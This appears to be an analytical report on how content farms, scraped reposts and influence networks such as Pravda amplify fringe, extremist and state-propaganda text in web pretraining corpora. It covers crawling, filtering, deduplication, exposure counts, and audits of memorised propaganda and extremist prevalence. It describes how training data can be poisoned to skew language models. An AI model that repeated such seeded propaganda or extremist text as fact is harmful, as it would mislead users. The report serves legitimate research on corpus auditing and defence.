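# How content farms and scraped reposts amplify fringe text in pretraining corpora

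## How web pages become training text and why copies matter

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. It first learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now often contains trillions of words, mostly from the public web. Some texts appear at hundreds or thousands of web addresses because other sites have copied them. If many of those copies reach the corpus, the model trains on the same words repeatedly, so how much a text affects training depends partly on how often people and programs have copied it.

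This report examines how copying affects fringe text, meaning text that promotes views far outside the mainstream. A content farm is a site that publishes large amounts of cheaply produced text, often copied or machine-made, to earn advertising money, links or influence. A scraped repost is text copied from one site, usually with an automatic tool, and published on another. Together, content farms and scraped reposts could give a small website's text a large place in a corpus. Whether they do depends on every step between the web page and the finished model.

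Some fringe text is extremist, meaning that it promotes an ideology of violence, hatred or hostile action against another group, though researchers who count such text draw the line in different places. A manifesto that urges attacks on immigrants is extremist, while an essay claiming that NASA staged the Moon landings is only fringe. State-coordinated media, a form of state propaganda, is news that a government has scripted or selected for publication, and it may be entirely mainstream in the country where it appears. Unlike a manifesto writer, a government can also place one article in many established newspapers on the same morning, so evidence about how state news reaches a corpus does not necessarily apply to extremist text.

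### What Common Crawl collects

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the results away. Its crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more, produces a new snapshot roughly every month. The latest snapshot holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI run their own crawlers, so findings about open corpora apply to those companies' models only by analogy.

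The crawler has to choose. Links in an average monthly crawl point to more than 25 billion different addresses, of which it can fetch about a tenth. Since 2017 the choice has rested mainly on a measure from network theory, harmonic centrality, as Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, learned from interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer in mid-2023. For a domain *x*, the measure is

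$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where *d(y,x)* is the smallest number of links that lead from domain *y* to domain *x*. A direct link from another domain adds 1 to the score, a two-step route adds one half, and a domain with no route to *x* adds nothing. The importance of the linking domain plays no part. Common Crawl's engineers prefer this measure to PageRank, Google's classic ranking method, because they find it harder for link spammers to manipulate.

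The score sets a page budget for each domain. In 2022 the limit was up to 35 million addresses for the top domains, and 1,000 for domains ranked below 64 million or new to the crawler (Nagel 2023, *Common Crawl*). The crawler also favours addresses that are new or that it has not fetched for some time. An essay on an obscure site therefore competes for one of perhaps a thousand places, while a repost on a heavily linked platform draws on a much larger budget. Copying can thus help a text before any filter has run. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Using a statistical model of the crawls from 2020 to 2025, they estimate that about 40 percent of the domains in the crawler's pool belong to a core that recurs in every crawl, while the rest appear intermittently.

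The result is not a representative sample of the web. The crawl favors heavily linked sites by design, and some large sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) reported in June that English made up roughly 41 percent of the latest crawl. One likely reason is that the crawler runs from the United States and requests English pages, which multilingual sites then tend to serve. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) lists representativeness of the open web among the foundation's values, but this is a goal the archive has not met. The engineer Baack interviewed called the archive "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses he knew existed.

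Common Crawl keeps hate speech on purpose. Its director told Baack that a researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in some country needs it to be in the archive, and that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". Baack's longer report for Mozilla, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), describes a drawback of this policy, which is that text useful for studying hate speech may lead a language model to produce harmful output. Since October 2025 the archive has come with quality and topic labels, which Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) presents as an aid to users who want to filter, but the pages themselves remain in the archive.

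Common Crawl treats spam more strictly, though for practical reasons. Its *November 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) calls spam "a valid object of research" but announces the first active measures against it. A month earlier, the crawler had fetched 56 million pages from a network of 70,000 interlinked spam domains, 1.5 percent of that crawl. Common Crawl now caps the number of subdomains it will visit per domain and tries to block the worst clusters. These measures are meant to protect the crawler, so they do little to stop a content farm that reposts articles without leading the crawler through a large network of links.

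### From archive to corpus

Corpus builders process the archive before training on it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, describes its procedure in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the open models of that name.

Turning web pages into training text begins with extraction, in which a program tries to pull the readable text out of a stored page that is mostly code, menus and other layout elements. The choice of program can affect the quality of the trained model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compared small models that differed only in how their training text was extracted, and the extraction that left in less menu text produced the better model.

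The pages then go through quality filters, which are rules and classifiers that discard pages as unsuitable for training. The Olmo 3 team removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols or internally repetitive, and then documents with common spam phrases. A language classifier kept only English documents. Few of the quality filters in the Olmo 3 pipeline test the claims on a page.

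After filtering, the Olmo 3 team removed copies. Deduplication groups documents that a matching method treats as copies of one another into duplicate clusters, then keeps only one or a few from each. A near-duplicate shares most of its wording with another document but isn't identical to it. Builders can deduplicate each snapshot separately or all snapshots together, which is called global deduplication. The Olmo 3 team removed exact copies globally, then near-duplicates in large batches.

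| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

In the last step, the team sorted the remaining web pages by topic and estimated quality, sampled some groups more heavily than others, and mixed in academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Web pages from Common Crawl supplied 76 percent of the mix's 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Other teams order the steps differently, and some remove copies before filtering.

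### Where repetition comes from

Deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that had passed the Olmo 3 filters. Reposting is only one of several causes of this repetition.

Content farms add to one cause of duplication, the copying of text from one site to another. The web has many aggregators and mirrors, and newspapers routinely run the same agency article. In each case, someone has decided to republish the text or has written a program that does so.

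Common Crawl's archive can hold many captures of a page that nobody has copied, because the crawler returns to addresses it has visited before. About 65 percent of the pages in the November 2026 snapshot came from such addresses. Nagel counted 240 billion captures of 70 billion unique addresses over the archive's history to early 2023, an average of 3.4 per address. The crawler limits these repeats in two ways. It revisits pages that never change less and less often, as Common Crawl (2026) explains. When several addresses carry identical content, it also marks all but one as duplicates and revisits the duplicates at longer intervals, according to the mailing-list thread *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*. Still, a static page can gather captures for years, and every repost of it gathers captures of its own.

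Templates repeat text such as menus, footers and author bios across a site's pages. Most of this is harmless, but a slogan in the footer of a 5,000-page site appears 5,000 times.

Finally, builders repeat some text deliberately. The Olmo 3 pool contained 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and the training mix contained 152 billion, so the average page appeared between four and five times in training. This upsampling happens after deduplication, and as the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) observes, a builder who has removed all near-duplicates can only repeat a single version of each text. Upsampling should rarely favour fringe text unless a quality classifier scores it highly.

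*Dolma* (2024) gives the best indication of how much repeat crawling and copying between addresses each contribute, because it documents an earlier corpus whose builders removed repetition in separate steps. Keeping one capture per address eliminated 53.2 percent of documents. Removing identical documents at different addresses then eliminated 14.9 percent of the remainder, or about 7 percent of the original number. On these figures, repeat crawling produced far more duplicate documents than copying between addresses did. The comparison is rough, however. The 14.9 percent includes empty pages and pages with two addresses on the same site, which inflates it as a measure of reposting. It also misses every repost that differs from its source even slightly, such as in the headline, and the first step had already removed repeated captures of reposts.

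### The exposure count

For the model, what matters is how often a text comes up in training. The exposure count is the number of times a model sees a text, or a near-duplicate of it, during training. Let *R* be the set of records of the text, meaning stored documents that contain it, that survive into the corpus, and let *n<sub>r</sub>* be the number of times training samples record *r*. Then

$$E=\sum_{r\in R} n_r$$

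Suppose an essay appears on 40 sites and the crawler captures each page in five snapshots, making 200 records. If all of them pass the filters and the builder trains once on everything, *E* is 200. If deduplication catches every copy, running it within each snapshot leaves five records, and running it across all snapshots leaves one. If the builder values the essay enough to train on that one record four times, *E* is 4. *E* can also be 0, because a training mix may leave out part of the pool. The Olmo 3 mix, for example, contains 4.51 trillion of the 8.14 trillion web tokens available.

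When deduplication keeps one document per cluster, whether one copy survives depends on the others, so multiplying the number of copies on the web by the usual survival rate gives the wrong estimate of *E*. Suppose a page has a 15 percent chance of passing the filters, close to the overall rate for Olmo 3, and deduplication follows. Multiplying would give 1.5 survivors for ten copies, but at most one can remain. The extra copies do raise the chance that the text survives at all. If each copy passed or failed the filters independently, that chance would be 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80 percent, compared with 15 percent for a single page. In practice, copies share most of their wording and tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure is somewhere between the two.

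The choice of which copy to keep also matters. Penedo and colleagues keep a random member of each cluster of near-duplicates. The Olmo 3 team keeps the one with the latest crawl date, so a recent repost can displace the original. If a builder deduplicates before filtering and the page that was kept fails the filter, the text is lost because the other copies have already been removed.

The exposure count also differs from the text's share of the corpus. A 1,000-token essay that a model sees 100 times makes up less than two parts in a hundred million of the Olmo 3 mix. Doubling the corpus with other material would halve that share but leave the count at 100. Suppose the model instead saw 100 different essays of the same length, all in favour of the same ideology, once each. Their combined share would be the same as that of the repeated essay, but each would have a count of 1.

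### What repetition does in training

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Training tries to reduce the total error, or loss:

$$L=\sum_{d}E_d\,\ell_d,\qquad \ell_d=-\sum_i \log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here *d* runs over the distinct texts, *E<sub>d</sub>* is the exposure count of each, and *ℓ<sub>d</sub>* measures how badly the model predicts its tokens *w<sub>i</sub>*. The formula fits near-duplicates only approximately. A text with an exposure count of 100 gets 100 times the weight of a text seen once. The formula does not account for who wrote a text or whether 100 people or one script put it online. Each further pass does tend to change the model less, because a model that already predicts a passage well has little error left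 to correct.

Repetition in training data can have two effects. One is memorization, the ability to reproduce a training text closely when given its beginning. The other is a change in the views that a model expresses, in its own words, when someone asks about the subject. Either can occur without the other. A model might continue a manifesto word for word from its first sentence and still reject the manifesto's claims when answering a question. Another might lean towards a claim that appeared in its training data in a thousand different wordings, without being able to recite any of them.

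Test results also depend on whether researchers test a model before or after post-training. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, so a chatbot that declines to recite a manifesto may still have the text stored from pretraining.

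## How content farms and reposting sites multiply a text

Websites copy text for different reasons, which tend to determine how much of the original wording survives. A copy that keeps the wording adds to the text's exposure count if it reaches the corpus, while a translation or thorough rewrite may repeat the same claims without adding to that count.

### Who copies and why

Many sites copy articles to earn advertising revenue, since ads bring in money from visits no matter who wrote the text, and copying costs almost nothing. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes how Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist, tracks news sites that publish AI-generated articles. Of the roughly 75 he had found by May 2024, at least a quarter consisted of plagiarised articles. More than 40 French media outlets later took legal action against one such site, which copied some 6,000 articles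 a day.

Other copiers sell links. Search engines treat links to a site as a sign of its importance, so businesses pay other sites to link to them. The sellers run link farms, groups of sites whose articles exist mainly to hold the paid links. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* reports that the people behind the French sites are largely specialists in raising search rankings and earn their money from links and ads.

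Both businesses depend on search engines and recommendation feeds, which gives them a reason to change the wording. Manach found that some sites translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews into French. Others used a language model to paraphrase articles by real journalists, to avoid accusations of "duplicate content". He also saw a single journalist publish 500 articles in a day, including several versions of the same stories.

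Syndicated articles and press releases keep most of their original wording when they are republished. A news agency licenses an article to many newspapers, whose editors may change the headline or cut the ending. A press-release service sends a client's announcement to many sites, which usually publish it whole, including the phone number at the bottom.

In 2022, the European Union banned RT, a news outlet that the Russian government funds. For *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (2024), Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues searched other sites for copies of 1,547 RT articles from 2023. The tool they used queries search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker, then compares the wording of the results with the original. They found identical or nearly identical articles on roughly 400 other domains. Some of these were mirrors, which reproduce another site's pages at a new address, often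 to get around a block. Others were news aggregators, imitation local newspapers, state-controlled outlets in several countries, and a men's-interest site that took its world news almost entirely from RT. Reposters often removed the author's name, which leaves a near-duplicate that a test for exact copies would miss.

Schafer and colleagues could not tell whether the reposting sites acted from conviction or only wanted traffic. Some were conspiracy and hate sites, so fringe sites do copy text this way, though here they were copying state news.

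Some networks exist for political influence. The best known is Pravda. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates such operations, describes it in *“Pravda” Network* as several hundred aggregators that republish material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels, and links it to an IT company in Crimea. CheckFirst often works with the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* puts the network's output at more than 3.7 million articles. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that the network spread to more countries and languages in Europe, Africa and Asia during 2024. An operation like this can multiply a text by republishing it on many sites in the original language and by producing versions in other languages.

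### A measurement from before AI rewriting

The most direct study of copying in Common Crawl is Ardi and Heidemann's *Precise Detection of Content Reuse in the Web* (2019), which uses pages from 2009 and 2010. They split 2.86 billion files into 40.5 billion chunks, mainly at the HTML tags that mark paragraphs. For each chunk they computed a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text and practically always different otherwise. They then counted matching hashes to find how often each chunk occurred.

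They then drew a random sample of 100 chunks from those that occurred more than 100,000 times and classified them by hand. Eighty-three were parts of templates, such as menus and forms. Six were commercial and another five possibly so, hence the paper's estimate that 6 to 11 percent of widespread duplication is for commercial gain. Five of the six commercial chunks were advertising or tracking scripts. The sixth was an article copied from *The Times* of London with a travel insurance advertisement inserted. The estimate therefore reflects repeated parts of web pages, including program code, and gives almost no indication of how many articles content farms repost.

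In a second search of the same crawl, Ardi and Heidemann looked for text from a known source, a June 2008 snapshot of English Wikipedia. They searched for the snapshot's 75 million distinct chunks of more than 100 characters and found some of this text on more than 100,000 sites. They then examined the 40 places with the most matching text. Five belonged to Wikipedia's own family of sites, one was a false match, and the other 34 were outside copies, including a ring of 13 clones that linked to one another and carried an advertisement on every page.

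The finding that 86 percent of Wikipedia copies were commercialized comes from those 34 sites. The researchers were unsure of the purpose of three of them. The sample included only the heaviest copiers, so the percentage doesn't cover a site that borrowed two paragraphs for a school project.

In that crawl, spammers usually did not disguise their copying, so a method that requires identical paragraphs could find the copies. But changing a single character in a chunk of text changes its hash. Now that a language model can reword an article for a fraction of a cent, the same method would miss much of what Manach describes.

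### How many AI-written farms there are

Published counts of AI content farms differ widely because they are based on different criteria. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 by March. It counts a site if a substantial share of the content is AI-generated, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would think human journalists had produced it. A commercial detector flags candidates, and analysts review them. In March, NewsGuard was adding 300 to 500 sites a month, and by July its total had reached 3,749 in 16 languages.

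Manach's list is about four times as long, with 15,000 sites in French alone. He checks whether the named journalists exist, how quickly they publish, who owns the domain, and which other sites share its advertising account. He does not use automatic detectors, which he considers too error-prone. GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), an audience study by a French publishers' association and its partners, uses the same list. Neither Manach nor NewsGuard sampled the web at random, so their totals are lower bounds and do not show what share of the web the farms make up.

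Manach attributes more than three quarters of the sites to fewer than 300 publishers. About 100 of these publishers run link farms of more than 20 news sites, and some have over 10,000. A single operator on that scale could publish a text, or thousands of variants of it, on more domains than any newspaper chain owns.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study on which Ardi also worked, used a random sample of 117,069 sites that Common Crawl had archived since 2020. A detector scored 15 pages of English prose from each site, and a simple classifier then classified the site from the spread of those scores, which is more reliable than judging a single page. In tests, the method wrongly flagged about one human-written site in 800. It classified 7.3 percent of the sample as mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0 percent among sites first archived in the second half of 2022, 25.0 percent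 for the first half of 2025, and 20.9 percent for early 2026.

The recent dip may be an artifact of the detector, which often fails on text from newer models. In September 2026 the team built 67 test sites with an updated commercial website builder, and the method caught none of them. The true share is therefore probably higher.

The machine-written sites in the sample include content farms, but many belong to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses, so the figure is not a count of farms. One group of 18 sites, each devoted to a narrow subject such as eggs, shares a Google advertising account and has published more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 sites all run identical software, carry no ads and link to customers of a Russian link-selling network. Some farms also take over abandoned domains. The former address of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, later hosted generic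 posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites may still link to such a domain, which would give it a larger page budget in Common Crawl than a new domain receives.

He and Govindan also discarded every page that failed the quality filter built for the Dolma corpus, so each site they classified as machine-written had at least 15 pages that passed.

Two other teams measured pages instead of sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and estimated the detectors' false alarm rate using pages from before chatbots. After correcting for both false alarms and missed detections, they estimate that a language model had written or edited text on 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 snapshot, and on 32.8 percent of English-only pages.

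In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the American polling organization Pew Research Center found a much lower share in the same archive, 10 percent of 10,000 English pages from July. They used one of the same detectors without such a correction and counted only text with signs of substantial AI editing, whereas Visokay and colleagues counted any AI revision. These choices probably explain much of the gap. The age of the pages also affects the share, because most archived pages predate chatbots. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35 percent showed signs of AI authorship.

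AI text is most common on poorly linked sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up 27.5 percent of pages in the least central group of domains, which includes 90 percent of all domains, compared with 11.6 percent in the most central group. Common Crawl allots few pages to each of these poorly linked domains, but there are so many that the two least central groups still supply about 70 percent of the pages with usable text.

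None of these teams counted copies. A detector can't distinguish a page that a model wrote from scratch from one it paraphrased from a conspiracy blog. If farms mostly paraphrase, they may add hundreds of versions of a claim to the archive while the exposure count of the original text stays at one.

### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) is the closest attempt to follow particular texts from website to model. It covers state propaganda and the public relations firms that distribute it, but does not test extremist text.

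DFRLab first searched Common Crawl's index for pages from several influence operations. It then gave the opening sentence of known articles to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base to see whether the model would continue with the original wording. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
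| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 in November 2025 | Too recent for a proper test |
| RT article on US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No text reproduced |
| Glassbridge sites | Empty shells in the pages checked | No text reproduced |
| Chinese state television press release | Readable text | Almost word for word |

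The number of Pravda pages grew about a thousandfold in a year. The site makes crawling easy by publishing a sitemap, a file that lists its pages for crawlers, and DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's selection system also came to assign the domain a higher value. Links from other sites could have raised that value. For example, Wikipedia articles have cited domains in the network. If Common Crawl's link data includes such a link, it would shorten the path to Pravda from every site that links to Wikipedia.

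The 40,000 pages are a count of archived articles, which does not measure how often any one text appears. Even if all of them were in one snapshot of the current size, they would make up only about two pages in every 100,000. DFRLab predicts that this concentration "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit provides no direct evidence for that, since it could not test a model trained on the pages.

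Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites resembling independent news outlets. Those sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running that code, so the copies DFRLab checked contained no article text. Even a thousand copies of such a page would add no article text to a corpus unless one of the copying sites stored the text in the page itself.

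Press releases on the same domains do not depend on JavaScript, and Common Crawl captured them. Llama reproduced one almost verbatim, in which China Global Television Network announced a documentary on the Iraq War. It also gave the correct phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge. The documentary announcement had gone out through PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so Llama may have learned it from copies unconnected to Glassbridge.

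### Why the RT result does not isolate copying

The audit's comparison between RT and Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, cannot establish that 17 copies of one text outweigh 10,000 pages of different texts. The claim may still be true, and later sections describe controlled evidence that repetition strengthens memorization.

The figure of 17 counts captures of one RT article, while the figure of 10,000 counts pages across the whole Reliable Russian News site. If those pages were, say, 5,000 articles captured twice each, every article would have had far fewer captures than the RT piece. The audit does not give the number of captures per article for the site.

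RT's biolabs article may also have had many more than 17 copies. Schafer and colleagues found RT articles from the same year on hundreds of other domains, but the audit includes no search for reposts of this one. Such copies would make repetition a more plausible explanation for the result, though the amount of repetition would still be unknown.

As DFRLab acknowledges, Meta filters, scores and deduplicates its data before training, and it has not published the resulting corpus. Meta might have removed Reliable Russian News entirely, in which case the model never saw the text and the failed test has nothing to do with copying. Or deduplication might have reduced the 17 captures to one, in which case the model memorized the article for some reason other than repetition.

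The choice of articles is another problem. DFRLab reports results for a single RT article and does not say how many Reliable Russian News articles it tried. Nor does it report testing an RT article that Common Crawl had captured only once, which would have been the natural comparison. A proper test would need many articles from one outlet, similar in length and date and differing mainly in their number of copies, and a record of which copies survived into the training data.

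### A much larger Pravda count

*The Digital Poisoners* gives a far higher figure for Pravda. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for pages from 306 domains and found 1,966,501 in 2024 alone, about 50 times DFRLab's total for late 2025.

Much of the gap comes from differences in scope. DFRLab's count covered one English-language domain, while Brandizzi's covered hundreds of domains but left out English text because he lacked the computing power to process it. The two counts therefore share almost no pages, and both could be correct.

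Scope does not explain Brandizzi's dates, however. He reports 879,992 documents for 2020, but CheckFirst dates the network's campaign to 2022 and the English site goes back only to 2023. A likely explanation is that his list includes ordinary newspapers such as *Ukrainska Pravda*, an independent Ukrainian news site, and *Pravda*, a long-established Slovak daily. Ukrainian and Slovak each account for about a third of his documents. He began by searching for any address that contained "pravda", then assembled his list from the work of DFRLab and Recorded Future, a security company. His post does not include the list, so the presence of these newspapers is an inference.

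Brandizzi cautions that not everything on these domains is propaganda. He used a model that measures similarity of meaning to compare the documents with phrases such as "NATO aggression" and "liberation of Donbas", and classed only 2.68 percent as "hardcore propaganda". Even that figure could include news reports that quote such phrases to dispute them.

The same doubt affects his most striking result, which comes from Nemotron, a filtered corpus made by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its high-quality portion contained 30 documents per million from the domains he studied, against 2 per million in the low-quality portion. Brandizzi suggests that quality filters struggle to catch subtle propaganda, but a working filter would produce the same pattern if many of the documents came from established newspapers.

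## How much extremist text the corpora contain and how much of it is copied

The Pravda counts concern state propaganda. The best estimate for extremist text comes from *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026), which uses a random sample of 200,000 documents from the Dolma corpus. It estimates that about 1 document in 2,000 contains extremist text or hate speech. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not count copies, and could not have detected them in a sample of that size.

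### The Dolma audit

Researchers do not agree on what extremism is, so Nikolaev and Mattheis used three definitions. The British government defines it as promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make either easier for others. J. M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid gives a longer list of traits, including intolerance, refusal to compromise and a readiness to use political violence.

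Four language models labeled every document yes or no, once for each of the three definitions and once with a combined prompt for whether it met any of them. The combined prompt also served as a test, because a model that applies the definitions consistently should flag at least as many documents with it as with any single definition. Llama 3.3 failed this test, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but 1,262 with the combined prompt. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then checked every flagged document.

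| Model | Flagged with the combined prompt | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 |

The first counts differ more than threefold, but the confirmed counts are fairly close. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same model did all the confirming.

Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then closely read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. A text counted as extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist figures or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. Ten texts qualified. Nine were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. Another six were hate speech, meaning they expressed hatred of a group without any extremist narrative.

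The other 14 included four news reports and four texts that were violent or fiercely partisan but not extremist. Another four dealt with local politics outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis could not judge them without more context. One text tried to make extreme ideas look mainstream, and one was harmless. Five of the ten texts found with the British definition were extremist, compared with three for Schmid's and two for Berger's. Berger's emphasis on hostility between groups brought in four of the six hate-speech texts.

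The 16 extremist and hateful texts all came from different domains. These included white nationalist blogs, a parody encyclopedia, and an archive where investigators had published leaked chats from extremist groups. Extremist text can therefore enter a corpus when people republish it to expose it. Most of the openly extremist sites had only one document in the whole sample, so a blocklist of such sites would have removed little.

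Nikolaev and Mattheis also looked up Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organized harassment, and found five documents. That would scale up to about 125,000 in all of Dolma, although such a small count is compatible with anything from roughly 40,000 to 290,000.

None of the 30 texts was jihadist, and only one news report concerned jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove jihadist material more strictly because official lists of banned terrorist organizations concentrate on it, or that Dolma's sources happen to contain little of it. Dolma is also an English corpus, so it excludes Arabic text. With only ten extremist texts, the absence could be partly chance. If a quarter of the extremist text in Dolma were jihadist, ten random picks would include none about 6 percent of the time.

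### From 30 texts to hundreds of thousands

Since 16 of the 30 texts were extremist or hateful, Nikolaev and Mattheis assume that roughly half of the confirmed documents are too. That makes about 100 documents in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents, excluding computer code, so this rate implies 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. They conclude that even if they overcounted tenfold, the corpus still holds hundreds of thousands. For extremist text alone, without the hate speech, the same reasoning gives a rate of about 1 in 3,000.

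With around 100 of these documents in the sample, chance would move the count by only about 20 percent either way, although Nikolaev and Mattheis warn that an estimate for such rare documents could vary a lot from sample to sample. A bigger problem is that Mattheis read so few texts. If 16 of 30 qualify, the true share among the confirmed documents could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 percent, and a second expert might have sorted the texts differently.

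Nikolaev and Mattheis call the estimate a lower bound because nobody checked the documents that the models rejected, and some of those may be extremist. The tenfold allowance leaves plenty of room for the other errors, so "hundreds of thousands" is fairly safe, though "1 in 2,000" is a rough figure.

### Why other audits report higher rates

Earlier figures are up to a hundred times as high. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2020. HateSonar, a classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02 percent of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24 percent. The third detector flagged the 6.38 percent of pages that contained at least three terms from a list of hateful words and phrases.

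The three detectors gave similar rates but often flagged different pages. The word list found racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race, while many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's rate fell from 17.78 percent to 1.16 percent when the threshold rose from at least one listed term per page to at least ten. A long page is more likely than a tweet to contain a listed word, whatever the page is about.

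To separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4o classify a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, FineWeb and the older C4. GPT-4o labeled each page safe, "topical" (such as a news report about a riot) or "toxic" in each of five categories. Toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of each sample, but most of them were toxic for sexual content, self-harm or illegal activities. Pages toxic for hate and violence made up 0.2 percent of the Common Crawl sample and 0.3 percent of each filtered sample.

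The category closest to fringe text is "ideological harm", which includes conspiracy theories, health misinformation and political radicalization. Toxic pages in this category made up 0.2 percent of the Common Crawl sample, 0.5 percent of C4 and 0.6 percent of FineWeb. The category is broad enough to include a Reddit thread with an abusive title about conservatives, one of the examples Mendu and colleagues give. Filters remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of the pages that remain, so the higher figures for C4 and FineWeb do not mean that filtering added harmful pages.

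| Method | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Three hate-speech detectors, Common Crawl | 4.0–6.4% |
| GPT-4o, toxic hate and violence, three sources | 0.2–0.3% |
| GPT-4o, toxic ideological harm, three sources | 0.2–0.6% |
| First models in the Dolma audit | 0.2–0.6% |
| After GPT-4o mini's check | 0.11–0.14% |
| Estimate after expert reading | about 0.05% |

Before any rechecking, the models in the Dolma audit flagged about the same share of documents as GPT-4o did for Mendu and colleagues. The gap between the two published results therefore comes more from how often someone rechecked the flagged documents than from differences between the corpora.

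Rechecking matters because extremist text is rare. Suppose that 100 documents in 200,000 are extremist and that a detector finds all of them but also flags 1 percent of the others by mistake. It will wrongly flag about 2,000 documents, 20 for every extremist one, and the measured rate will be about 1 percent instead of 0.05 percent. News reports are a common source of such mistakes because they quote the hateful statements they describe.

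Mendu and colleagues tested their method on 491 pages that two experts had labeled. For toxic hate and violence, it flagged 61 percent of the pages it should have, and 73 percent of its flags were correct. They chose the test pages to include plenty of harmful material, so the method's accuracy on a random web page is harder to know.

Toxic language is a wider category still, because it includes insults that have nothing to do with politics. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic toxicity classifier on ten corpora and found toxic language in 1 to 16.5 percent of documents, depending on the corpus. None of these higher figures measures how much extremist text the training data contains.

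### Why a sample cannot measure copying

Nikolaev and Mattheis sampled 200,000 of about 5 billion documents, or 1 in 25,000. If a text has *k* copies in the corpus, the average number of times it will appear in such a sample is

$$k\times\frac{200{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{k}{25{,}000}$$

A text with 1,000 copies would appear in the sample 0.04 times on average. It would have about a 4 percent chance of appearing at all and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at least twice, the minimum needed to notice the copying. A text would need around 42,000 copies to have an even chance of appearing at least twice.

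Two hypothetical corpora each have 5 billion documents, of which 2.5 million are extremist. In one, every extremist document is different, while the other has only 2,500 distinct extremist texts, each appearing 1,000 times. A sample of 200,000 documents from either corpus would contain about 100 extremist ones. In the heavily copied corpus, those 100 would include only about two matching pairs on average. The chance of finding a match among 16 of them, the number Mattheis confirmed as extremist or hateful, would be about 5 percent.

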